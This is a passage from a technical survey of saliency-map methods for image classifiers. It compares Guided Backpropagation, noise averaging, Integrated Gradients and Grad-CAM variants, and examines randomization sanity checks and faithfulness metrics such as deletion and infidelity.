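2. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight in the final layer.
3. GBP keeps only the filters whose final weight is positive. In the sum, their random differences cancel, while the slight resemblance to the patch accumulates.
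4. The plain gradient also keeps the filters with negative weights. These subtract about as much resemblance as the others add, which leaves noise.

The number of filters required is realistic. Nie and colleagues calculate that around 1,000 filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random network with 256 larger filters produced a recognizable image of a cat. The small patches matter because a random filter with few weights is more likely to resemble the patch it covers. When every hidden unit was connected to the whole image, 4,096 units produced only noise. Even 70,000 such units, on a smaller version of the picture, did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

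The theorem also suggests why averaged GBP maps should look cleaner. If GBP approximately returns its input, then the map of a noisy copy of an image is approximately that noisy copy, and averaging many such maps recovers the clean image. This would happen even in a network with random weights, so a cleaner map after averaging is not evidence that the map is more faithful.

Training makes the recovery partial, because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by picking two classes at random for each of 10,000 images and measuring the distance between the two maps. The distance was much smaller for GBP than for the gradient. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because noise alone can make two maps differ a great deal. The gradient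 maps were also far apart in a VGG-16 with random weights, which has not learned anything about classes.

Their other experiments are more convincing. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the GBP map stayed almost the same. They also loaded the trained weights into only some of the layers and left the rest random. When the convolutional layers were trained, the GBP map was almost the same whether the remaining layers, which turn the detected patterns into class scores, were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. So GBP depends on what the network has learned to detect, but hardly on how it uses those detections to choose a class.

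### Testing maps with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their randomization test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, which should change any map meant to help debug the model. They applied it to Inception v3, the network in the original noise-averaging experiments, replacing the weights in 17 steps from the output downwards. Separately, they randomized each layer on its own. They compared the maps before and after by rank correlation, by the directions of their edges, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which measures whether two pictures have similar local patterns.

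Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, but GBP maps did not, however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are partly made from GBP, did not change either. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that GBP maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no classifier.

A second test randomized the labels instead of the weights. Small networks were trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels, but they did no better than chance on new digits. The GBP maps changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A person looking at one would have had little reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing useful.

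GBP maps do change when the early layers are randomized, contrary to the earlier finding that they do not change at all. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues had kept the GBP and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical at that point. The corrected result agrees with what Nie and colleagues had seen. But Sixt and colleagues found that the GBP map stayed identical when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. Since that layer determines the class, they concluded that a method that ignores it cannot explain the prediction faithfully.

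They tested eight methods that alter backpropagation, using 200 validation images, and found that seven ignored the later layers. For three of the seven, they blame a rule that passes back only non-negative amounts, so each layer mixes the signals from above using weights that are never negative. After enough layers, every starting signal becomes nearly the same pattern, and the last layer can change only its strength. One pattern also came to dominate in a fourth method, PatternAttribution, but they could not prove that it must. When they compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, the methods whose signals converged on one pattern produced almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

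GBP fails for a different reason. The weights it multiplies by can be negative, and it applies a ReLU to the signal between multiplications, so Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie's analysis to explain its behaviour. In either case, if none of the maps for the noisy copies depends on the last layer, their average cannot depend on it either.

### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a saliency method fail a sanity check. Most ImageNet photographs and all the digit images show a single object, usually in the middle. A random network may respond to the object because there is nothing else to respond to. If a trained network also relies on the object, the two networks' saliency maps should look alike, so their similarity does not show that the method ignores the model.

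Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. The network was about 77% accurate. Its GBP maps highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while a random network's maps highlighted both. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and a second to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, GBP highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

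These results refute the claim that GBP maps are independent of the model, though Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps only by eye. They don't refute the narrower claim about later layers, because the two digit networks had learned to detect different things, so their convolutional filters could differ, and GBP depends on those filters. A harder test is to compare a single network's GBP maps for two classes in the same picture, and GBP does poorly on it.

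Another objection is that the measured similarity of two maps can depend on whether one takes absolute values before comparing them, a step that many people regard as part of drawing the picture. Suppose a map gives four pixels the scores (5, −4, 0.1, −0.2), and randomizing the network reverses every sign. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1, but with absolute values it is +1.

This choice affects real results too. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomized only the last layer of ResNet-50 and reported the average rank correlation between the maps before and after. A lower value means that the map changed more:

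| | Signs kept | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Map optimized for low infidelity | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the signs are kept, every method passes, and averaging makes the gradient map more sensitive to the randomization. When absolute values are used, the first four methods all do badly, and averaging makes the gradient map slightly less sensitive. The comparison does not include GBP, but GBP maps also have signs, so anyone testing them has to choose whether to keep the signs or take absolute values.

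Part of the increase may come from the image itself. Yeh and colleagues left out the multiplication by the image only for handwritten digits, so the ResNet-50 maps presumably include it. Multiplying two unrelated maps by the same image makes their large scores fall on similar pixels. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers, and found that the structure of the image dominated both products. They saw the same effect with Integrated Gradients on Inception v3, where a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks, although the rank correlation of the signed maps had dropped to zero almost immediately.

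Comparing the maps with their signs kept is the better test of whether the numbers depend on the network. Comparing absolute values is closer to what people will notice if they see the map in absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues recommended for ImageNet photographs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes the same discrepancy, in which some metrics could distinguish the trained network from the random one although the maps looked very similar.

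Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favour, because a method that gave every network a different random picture would pass easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that, for methods that leave the gradient unmodified, maps change when the network's weights are randomized. But it suggested that randomization may also make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map could be extra noise.

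The objections have not restored GBP's reputation. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still give it as their example of a method that fails sanity checks because of its modified backward pass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more charitable. It argues that maps from modified backpropagation display the input information used in a decision but do not score how important each input is. It also mentions that such methods have detected spurious correlations. This fits the espresso experiment, where GBP showed which object the network had learned to look for. But if this interpretation is right, people who read a GBP map as a ranking of pixels by importance are misreading it.

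### What averaged GBP looks like

Smilkov and colleagues compared GBP with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on the same photographs. GBP gave the sharpest maps but was prone to failure, especially on the uniform backgrounds where averaging the plain gradient helped most. They did not know why, but suggested that the smoothness of the class score might depend on the texture of the image.

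They tested pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, by scaling the maps for the two classes from 0 to 1 and subtracting one from the other. A method that separates the classes should show the cat in one colour and the dog in another. GBP seemed to do this worst, and they left the reason as an open question. Work by Nie and colleagues a year later likely explains why. If both GBP maps are mostly partial copies of the photograph, subtracting them leaves little.

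Smilkov and colleagues showed in a few examples, again judged by eye, that averaging GBP over noisy copies of an image made its maps look more coherent. They did not report whether it also improved the separation of classes. There is little reason to expect that it would, because a GBP map is partly a copy of the photograph, and averaging reduces the noise in that copy without making it differ between the cat and the dog.

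### Networks without ReLU

Springenberg and colleagues defined GBP only for ReLU units, so the rule does not carry over directly to most vision transformers, which use a smoother function called the GELU. A ReLU with a negative input is off, so blocking its signal loses nothing. A GELU with an input of −1 outputs about −0.16 and has a slope of about −0.08, so it is neither off nor active in the sense the rule requires. Transformers also contain attention layers, which multiply signals together, and the rule specifies no change for them.

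GBP has to be defined before it can be used on a network with GELUs instead of ReLUs. A program that changes the backward pass only at ReLUs would return the ordinary gradient map and label it GBP. Nie and colleagues accept this result for a purely linear model, saying that GBP reduces to the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues treat GBP as undefined in the same case. A program could instead block negative signals at each GELU, but that would be a new method, and the proof by Nie and colleagues covers only ReLU networks.

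Recent experiments on transformers have often used other kinds of map. Mehrpanah and colleagues, and Ye and Farnia, smoothed ordinary gradients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and applies the randomization test to its saliency maps. Randomizing the layers from the deepest to the shallowest changed these maps considerably. The maps from before and after randomization were more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation, which compares only their order.

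## Other combinations and why the order of steps matters

Noise averaging and Guided Backpropagation (GBP) are also used as steps in longer calculations that multiply one map by another, sum maps along a path, or add noise partway through. Several of these methods use the same steps in a different order, which can change the result. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of +1 in one noisy copy of an image and −1 in another. Averaging the derivatives and then taking the absolute value gives 0, while averaging their absolute values gives 1.

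Averaging gives the same result before or after any linear step, meaning one that only multiplies values by fixed numbers and adds them. The order can change the result when the step takes absolute values, squares values, applies a ReLU or a cap, or multiplies two quantities that both vary with the noise.

The order of steps also matters within noise averaging. Smilkov and colleagues' formula for SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the derivatives, but Sarpong and Commey write the method with absolute values inside the average. They point out that only the signed version is the gradient of a smoothed model. For the rippled function described earlier, whose slope swings between −4 and 6, the signed average is 1 and the average of the absolute values is about 3.2. A pixel with a steady slope of 2 scores 2 either way, so it ranks above the rippled pixel when the signs are kept and below it when absolute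 values are averaged.

### A fine map times a coarse one

Guided Grad-CAM combines GBP and Grad-CAM, which have opposite weaknesses. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that GBP showed fine detail but gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. Grad-CAM separated the animals but was too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation and multiplied it by the GBP map pixel by pixel. The resulting map for "tiger cat" showed the cat's stripes and left out the dog. Using a deconvnet instead of GBP gave similar results with more artefacts.

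The information about the class comes almost entirely from the coarse Grad-CAM map. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the 14 by 14 Grad-CAM cells covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have GBP scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for both classes, while the Grad-CAM value around them is 0.5 for the cat and 0.1 for the dog. Multiplying the two maps gives the pixels scores of 0.4 and 0.1 for the cat, and 0.08 and 0.02 for the dog. The dog's map is fainter here, but in both maps the first pixel's score is four times the second's.

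Selvaraju and colleagues took the highlighted stripes to be important for predicting "tiger cat". The product is evidence only that the network's filters respond to the stripes and that the region as a whole supports that prediction. It doesn't show that the stripes raised the score more than the plain fur between them.

Anyone who adds noise averaging to Guided Grad-CAM has to decide whether to multiply the GBP and Grad-CAM maps before or after averaging. Suppose a pixel has a GBP score of 2 and a Grad-CAM value of 1 in one noisy copy, and 0 for both in another. Multiplying first and then averaging gives 1. Averaging each map first gives 1 and 0.5, whose product is 0.5. Multiplying first gives higher scores to pixels that both methods highlight in the same copies.

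### Averaging and integrating

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, can incorporate noise in two natural ways. One way, Smoothed Integrated Gradients, is to make noisy copies of the image, compute a full Integrated Gradients map for each and average the maps. Smilkov and colleagues tried this in 2017 and judged by eye that it made the maps more coherent. *No Masks Needed* (2025), which derives outlines of objects from a classifier, applies this method through the Noise Tunnel function in the software library Captum.

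Integrated SmoothGrad reverses the order of the steps. It keeps the path between the baseline and the clean image, but replaces the gradient at each step with the average gradient over noisy copies of the image at that step. Nielsen, Epifano and colleagues proposed it as a new method in *Performance Evaluation of Combination Methods of Saliency Mapping Algorithms*.

The two methods evaluate the gradient at different points. With $\varepsilon$ for the noise and $\alpha$ for the position along the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, the points are:

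$$\text{Smoothed Integrated Gradients:}\quad x' + \alpha(x - x') + \alpha\varepsilon$$

$$\text{Integrated SmoothGrad:}\quad x' + \alpha(x - x') + \varepsilon$$

In smoothed Integrated Gradients, the noise shrinks along with the image as the path approaches the black baseline. With σ = 0.15, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.075 halfway along the path and zero at the baseline. Integrated SmoothGrad adds noise with the full standard deviation of 0.15 at every step, including at the baseline, where half of the noisy pixel values are darker than black and therefore invalid.

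The methods also multiply the accumulated gradient by different things. Integrated SmoothGrad multiplies it by the clean difference $x - x'$, while smoothed Integrated Gradients uses the noisy difference $x + \varepsilon - x'$ for each copy. A score with one pixel, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, shows both effects. With a baseline of 0, σ = 0.2 and very many samples, the results are:

| | White pixel (x = 1) | Black pixel (x = 0) |
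|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Integrated SmoothGrad | 0.92 | 0 |

Integrated SmoothGrad loses some of the white pixel's credit near the start of the path, where the noise often switches the ReLU off. Smoothed Integrated Gradients gives the black pixel some credit because the noisy copies are not exactly black, and the ReLU responds only to those brighter than black.

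Integrated SmoothGrad is easier to interpret. The averaged gradient is the gradient of the blurred model $S_\sigma$, so integrating it gives that model's Integrated Gradients map, apart from sampling error. Its scores add up to $S_\sigma(x) - S_\sigma(x')$. The scores of smoothed Integrated Gradients add up to $S_\sigma(x) - S_c(x')$, which blurs the model at the image but not at the baseline. Smoothed Integrated Gradients can also give a nonzero score to a pixel that equals its baseline value. Ordinary Integrated Gradients always gives such a pixel zero, so the smoothed map is not the ordinary Integrated Gradients map of any model with the same baseline.

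Nielsen and colleagues used 15 noisy copies and 50 steps, so each method took 15 × 50 = 750 gradient computations per image. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, and using that many would raise the count to 2,500.

Their other new method, Integrated GBP, replaces the gradient at each of the 50 steps with a GBP map. They argue that every approximation of the gradient introduces an error, so replacing the gradient should make the total more accurate. But the gradient at each step is already exact. The approximation comes from using a finite number of steps, and GBP doesn't improve that.

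GBP also breaks the property that the scores add up to the change in output. For the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1), which adds up to the network's output of 1. Integrated GBP gives (2, 0), because GBP blocks the negative signal for $x_2$ at every step. These scores add up to 2 and don't show that $x_2$ lowered the output.

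### Cheaper ways to get a cleaner integrated map

Another option is to blur the finished map, mixing the scores of neighbouring pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared this with noise averaging for Integrated Gradients and for gradient times input. The test arranged pictures of different classes in a grid and checked whether the map for each class highlighted the right cell. Noise averaging used 15 samples and the best noise level between 1% and 30%. Blurring still located the right cell significantly better in most cases, and it needed no extra passes through the network. It did not help gradient times input on ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The test measured localization, so it doesn't establish that a blurred map ranks individual pixels more faithfully.

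Adding more components doesn't always help either. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) averaged Integrated Gradients over eight noisy copies and six baselines, which takes 48 complete maps per image. With equal weights for all baselines, the combination did worse than plain SmoothGrad on Overlap, one of two metrics, for four of seven networks. When better-fitting baselines got more weight, it beat SmoothGrad on both metrics for all seven. Both versions averaged over noise, so the improvement came from the weights.

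The speckle may also come from the order in which the path reveals the image. A straight path from a black image adds broad structure and fine detail at the same rate. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), adding fine detail early can cause erratic gradients, which accumulate in the map. The paper's method follows a path that adds broad structure first.

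In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) replace the single baseline with many baselines drawn at random from the path. They prove that averaging over these baselines is the same as one path sum in which gradients closer to the image get more weight. The random sampling is therefore unnecessary, and for smooth models the numerical error falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps instead of its square root.

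With baselines drawn evenly from the path, the gradient at position α gets a weight of α. Kamalov and colleagues report that this reduces the variance from gradient noise by a factor of 1/3. If the noise at each step is independent, the variance does fall to $\int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = 1/3$ of its former value. But a pixel with the same slope all along the path also loses half of its score, since $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1/2$. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to 0.58 of its former value, so the pixel's score becomes about 15% noisier relative to the signal.

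### Noise inside class activation maps

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++, a 2018 refinement, gives each position in the feature map its own weight, computed from second and third derivatives, and counts only positive gradients. The aim is to highlight several objects of the same class in one image.

Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, added noise averaging to this method, but they did not average finished maps. They averaged the first, second and third derivatives over noisy copies of the image, put the averages into the Grad-CAM++ formulas, and built one map from the result. With $D^k_{ij,m}$ for the first derivative at position $(i, j)$ of feature map $k$ in noisy copy $m$, and $a^k_{ij}$ for the position's weight, feature map $k$ gets the weight

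$$w_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} D^k_{ij,m}\Big)$$

The ReLU is applied after averaging, so a derivative that is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half averages to zero and contributes nothing. This order avoids the fault of smoothed GBP described earlier, where such a fluctuation counts as evidence for the class.

The printed formula for $a^k_{ij}$ has the first derivative in its numerator, where Grad-CAM++ has the second derivative. This may be a misprint, but code that follows the formula as printed will not compute a smoothed version of Grad-CAM++.

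Omeiza and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, with five noisy copies and σ = 0.3, and judged a few images by eye. They saw that it highlighted more of a water bird's legs and more of a dog's body than the older methods did, which is evidence only that the maps look plausible. A later workshop paper on the same method, *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models* (2019), left measuring how well the maps point out bias to future work.

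SS-CAM, from Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, smooths a method that uses no gradients at all. The underlying method, Score-CAM, works as follows:

1. Stretch one feature map to the size of the image and scale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, so that only the regions where the feature map is active remain visible.
3. Run the masked image through the network. The class score, minus the score of a baseline image, becomes the feature map's weight.
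4. Repeat for every feature map, add up the weighted feature maps and keep the positive part.

SS-CAM repeats the third step with noise and averages the resulting scores. One version adds the noise to the feature map before masking, and the other adds it to the masked image. Either way, the noise changes only the weight of each feature map. The final sum uses the clean feature maps, so the result is a reweighted heatmap at the same coarse resolution rather than a smoothed gradient map.

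With ten noisy samples for each of the 512 feature maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the method needs 5,120 forward passes. Wang and colleagues also used strong noise, with σ = 2. In the version that adds noise to the masked image, this is about 45% of the range of pixel values, which is about 4.4 in each colour after standard rescaling. Smilkov and colleagues recommended an upper limit less than half as high.

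SS-CAM's results on 2,000 ImageNet pictures are mixed, although Wang and colleagues claim that it outperforms Score-CAM on both faithfulness and localization. The version with noisy feature maps beat Score-CAM in 49.8% of comparisons, and the version with noisy images did so in 47.8%. Noisy feature maps raised the share of highlighting inside the object's box from 40.76% to 41.55% on ResNet18, but lowered it from 39.56% to 37.07% on SqueezeNet, a smaller network.

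### A comparison of nine methods

Nielsen and colleagues are among the few to have compared smoothed GBP with both GBP and several other combinations. Their paper is undated, but its references run to 2020. They tested nine methods on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). A small convolutional network classified the digits, and ResNet18 classified the other two datasets.

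They rated the maps in two ways, each on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Visual coherence meant that the highlights covered the object and did not spill into the background. Edge differentiation meant that the object's edges stood out. In the table, each cell gives the ratings for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order:

| Method | Visual coherence | Edge differentiation |
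|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Very low, medium, very low | Very low, low, very low |
| Gradient times input | Very high, very low, low | Very high, low, low |
| SmoothGrad | Medium, high, medium | Medium, medium, high |
| Integrated Gradients | Very low, very low, medium | Medium, low, low |
| GBP | Low, low, high | Very low, medium, very high |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | High, low, medium | High, high, medium |
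| Smoothed GBP | Very low, medium, very high | Low, high, very high |
| Integrated SmoothGrad | Medium, low, medium | Medium, low, medium |
| Integrated GBP | Low, very low, medium | Low, very low, low |

Averaging raised four of GBP's six ratings by one step, left one unchanged and lowered one (the coherence of the digit maps). Integrated SmoothGrad, however, never scored higher than SmoothGrad and scored lower on three of the six ratings, although it took 50 times as many gradient computations. Integrated GBP scored higher than GBP on one rating and lower on four. The paper's summary that combinations "generally" give better results therefore fits the averaged methods better than the two new integrated ones.

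Nielsen and colleagues replaced the pixels that scored highest in each map with the image's mean value and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They used 500 images from MNIST and 100 each from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and replaced up to 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad, smoothed GBP and Integrated GBP did best on average across the three datasets.

Nielsen and colleagues found "minimal correlation" between the visual and quantitative assessments. Integrated GBP is the clearest example, with some of the worst visual ratings but one of the best quantitative results. Smoothed Integrated Gradients looked good but was not among the best in the quantitative test. SmoothGrad and smoothed GBP did well on both assessments. The researchers do not report a correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how weak the relationship was across all nine methods.

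The visual ratings are hard to rely on. The paper describes no independent raters and does not state how many people gave the ratings or whether they could see the methods' names. The ratings may be the researchers' own opinions, and they invented two of the nine methods themselves.

Another problem is that Nielsen and colleagues call their quantitative test ROAR, although it differs from the retraining benchmark of that name by Hooker and colleagues. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the original benchmark as removing the pixels with high saliency and then retraining the model. Nielsen and colleagues instead retrained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed, using one network for each level of removal, and erased the pixels chosen by each saliency map only when testing.

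The networks therefore learned to handle randomly scattered gaps, not the patterns that saliency maps produce. On the digits, validation accuracy was still 95% with 70% of the pixels removed at random, and fell to 74% with 90% removed. If deletion guided by a saliency map removes the whole outline of a digit, confidence may drop because those pixels were important or because training included no such gaps. The results are useful as a deletion test with some protection against the effects of unfamiliar images, but they are not directly comparable with published ROAR scores.

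### How drawing a map changes it

Visual ratings also depend on how scores are converted to brightness or colour. The simplest choice is to cap the highest scores. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) drew an Integrated Gradients map of a fireboat photograph without a cap, giving the highest score full brightness and scaling the rest in proportion. The map showed little more than the 500 strongest pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total score. The water jets on the left of the boat were visible, but those on the right were not.

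Among the strongest pixels that together held 75% of the positive total, the weakest had a twenty-fifth of the highest score. On a scale from 0 to 255, its brightness would be about 10, which looks black. Capping all scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio between the highest score and this pixel's score from 25 to 5, so the pixel became visible at a brightness of about 50. However, capping also makes the top 1% of pixels look equally important. Scores from GBP and from gradient times input had a similar spread.

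It is harder to decide whether to show signs. Smilkov and colleagues explain that the digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class. In photographs, a white ball on a dark background gives positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, so they found absolute values clearer. But Sundararajan and colleagues warn that without the signs, maps from two very different networks can look alike. They recommend showing experts both signs first, and hiding the negative scores only if they mostly repeat what the positive ones show, as when the two lie on either side of the same edge. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows maps both with signs and as absolute values.

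Multiplying a saliency map by the image can add structure that the map lacks, even when the map is random numbers, as described earlier. Smilkov and colleagues note that the products look simpler and sharper, but it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. The formula for Integrated Gradients includes this multiplication, so Integrated SmoothGrad and Integrated GBP do too. The multiplication may help explain why gradient times input got the top ratings on white digits with black backgrounds but did poorly on photographs. It can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients was rated very low for coherence on the same digits.

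Scaling each map separately makes maps hard to compare, because the strongest pixel in every map gets the same shade even if one map's scores are a hundred times larger than another's. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for a whole set of maps, based on the 99th percentile of all their scores.

How a saliency map is displayed also affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps matched the object in an image. The answers depended on whether the map was shown as a heatmap, contour lines or a binary mask. People were also more willing to accept maps that extended beyond the object than maps that covered too little of it.

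Some of these choices change the ranking of the pixels as well as the appearance of the map. Capping preserves the order of the pixels, apart from ties at the top, so it hardly affects a test that erases pixels in order of importance. Taking absolute values can move a pixel from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and multiplying by the image sets the score of every black pixel to zero. Two studies that make these choices differently can therefore report different faithfulness scores for the same method on the same network.

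## Faithfulness metrics and how smoothed maps score on them

Most faithfulness metrics alter an image and check whether the network responds as the saliency map implies. They differ in what they alter, how much, and which property of the map they use, so averaging over noisy copies looks like a large improvement on some metrics and a waste of computing time on others, sometimes for the same kind of map.

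### Erasing and restoring pixels

The deletion tests described earlier usually erase pixels by painting them black or an average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels that matter, the network's probability for the class should drop early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. With a blank start, insertion produces the same pictures as erasing the lowest-scoring pixels first, but in reverse order.

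Average drop, a metric that came in with Grad-CAM++, needs one altered picture per photograph. It scales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the highlighted regions stay visible. If $p_i$ is the class probability for photograph $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability for its masked version, then over $N$ photographs

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,p_i - q_i)}{p_i}$$

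A lower average drop is better. However, a map that gave every pixel the top score would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect 0, so average drop means little on its own.

None of the three metrics detects the fault in the Guided Backpropagation (GBP) map of the earlier two-input network, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (2, 1), the gradient map is (1, −1) and the GBP map is (1, 0), so the GBP map doesn't show that $x_2$ lowers the score. Both maps rank $x_1$ first, so with either map, deletion takes the score from 1 to −1 and then to 0, and insertion takes it from 0 to 2 and then to 1. Average drop is also the same for both, because the maps become identical when scaled to run from 0 to 1.

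### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity uses the scores themselves and not just their order. Yeh and colleagues define it by subtracting a random change $I$ from the image. A map $M$ implies that the output will fall by $I^\top M(x)$, which is each pixel's change times its score, added up. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between that prediction and the actual fall:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(M, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top M(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

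For the two-input network, let $I$ lower one input by 0.5, with each input equally likely. Lowering $x_1$ reduces the score by 0.5, as both maps predict. Lowering $x_2$ raises the score by 0.5. The gradient map predicts this too, but the GBP map predicts no change, for a squared error of 0.25. The GBP map's infidelity is the mean of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125.

Max-sensitivity does not involve the output at all. It is the largest distance between the map of an image and the map of any neighbour within a radius $r$:

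$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(M, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r}\|M(y) - M(x)\|$$

Both maps stay the same as long as neither input drops to zero, so for a small radius both get a perfect 0.

| At (2, 1) | Gradient map (1, −1) | GBP map (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score during deletion | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 0.125 |
| Max-sensitivity, *r* = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Only infidelity detects the missing evidence. Deletion would detect a map that ranks pixels in the wrong order, and max-sensitivity would detect one that changes sharply between near-identical images. A good score on one metric is therefore no reason to expect a good score on another. Max-sensitivity is the easiest to satisfy because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a map that never changes gets a perfect 0 whatever it shows.

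Infidelity has a weakness of its own, which is that the result depends on the changes one decides to try. Take the earlier toy classifier at (0.4, 0.9), where the second pixel is saturated. Its gradient map is (2, 0), and Integrated Gradients gives the second pixel 3.0, or 3.33 per unit of brightness. The squared errors for two different changes are:

| | Second pixel darkened by 0.1 | Second pixel painted black |
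|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients, per unit of brightness | 0.11 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues turn this dependence into a theorem. For a given distribution of changes, they derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity:

$$M^*(x) = \Big(\int II^\top d\mu_I\Big)^{-1}\int II^\top\,\mathrm{IG}(x, I)\,d\mu_I$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}(x, I)$ is the average gradient on the straight path from $x - I$ to $x$, and $\mu_I$ is the distribution of changes. The formula is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients, so it combines integration with something like smoothing. The choice of changes largely determines which map scores best. If each change is a tiny step in one pixel, the best map is the gradient map. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best map comes from erasing the pixels one at a time. If the changes erase random sets of pixels in a particular way, the best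 map is the Shapley value, the rule from economics mentioned earlier.

### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Averaging a map over noisy copies of the input should make it steadier. Yeh and colleagues prove that, for any saliency method, including GBP, the max-sensitivity of the averaged map is never larger than the average max-sensitivity of the maps that went into it.

It is less obvious that averaging should also lower infidelity. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it does:

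$$\mathrm{INFD}(\hat{M}, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \big(\text{average infidelity of the maps of the copies}\big)$$

Both constants describe the errors that result from using a noisy copy's map to predict how the output will change at the original image. $C_2$ is the squared average of these errors divided by the average of their squares. It is 1 if every copy's map makes the same error and close to 0 if the errors cancel. $C_1$ measures how much the network's actual response to a change varies between copies, relative to the size of the errors. It is small when the network responds similarly across the neighbourhood but its maps vary widely.

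The theorem is stated for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but it is informative only below 1/4. At 1/4 the denominator is zero, and above that the bound is negative, but a mean of squares cannot be negative. Even below 1/4, the bound guarantees an improvement only if $C_2$ is smaller than $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, which is 0.8 when $C_1 = 0.01$ and 0.4 when $C_1 = 0.09$. The limit of 1/4 arises because the proof drops a squared term. Keeping that term (by the triangle inequality) changes the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which gives a valid bound for any $C_1$ below 1. Neither version establishes how large the constants are in a real network.

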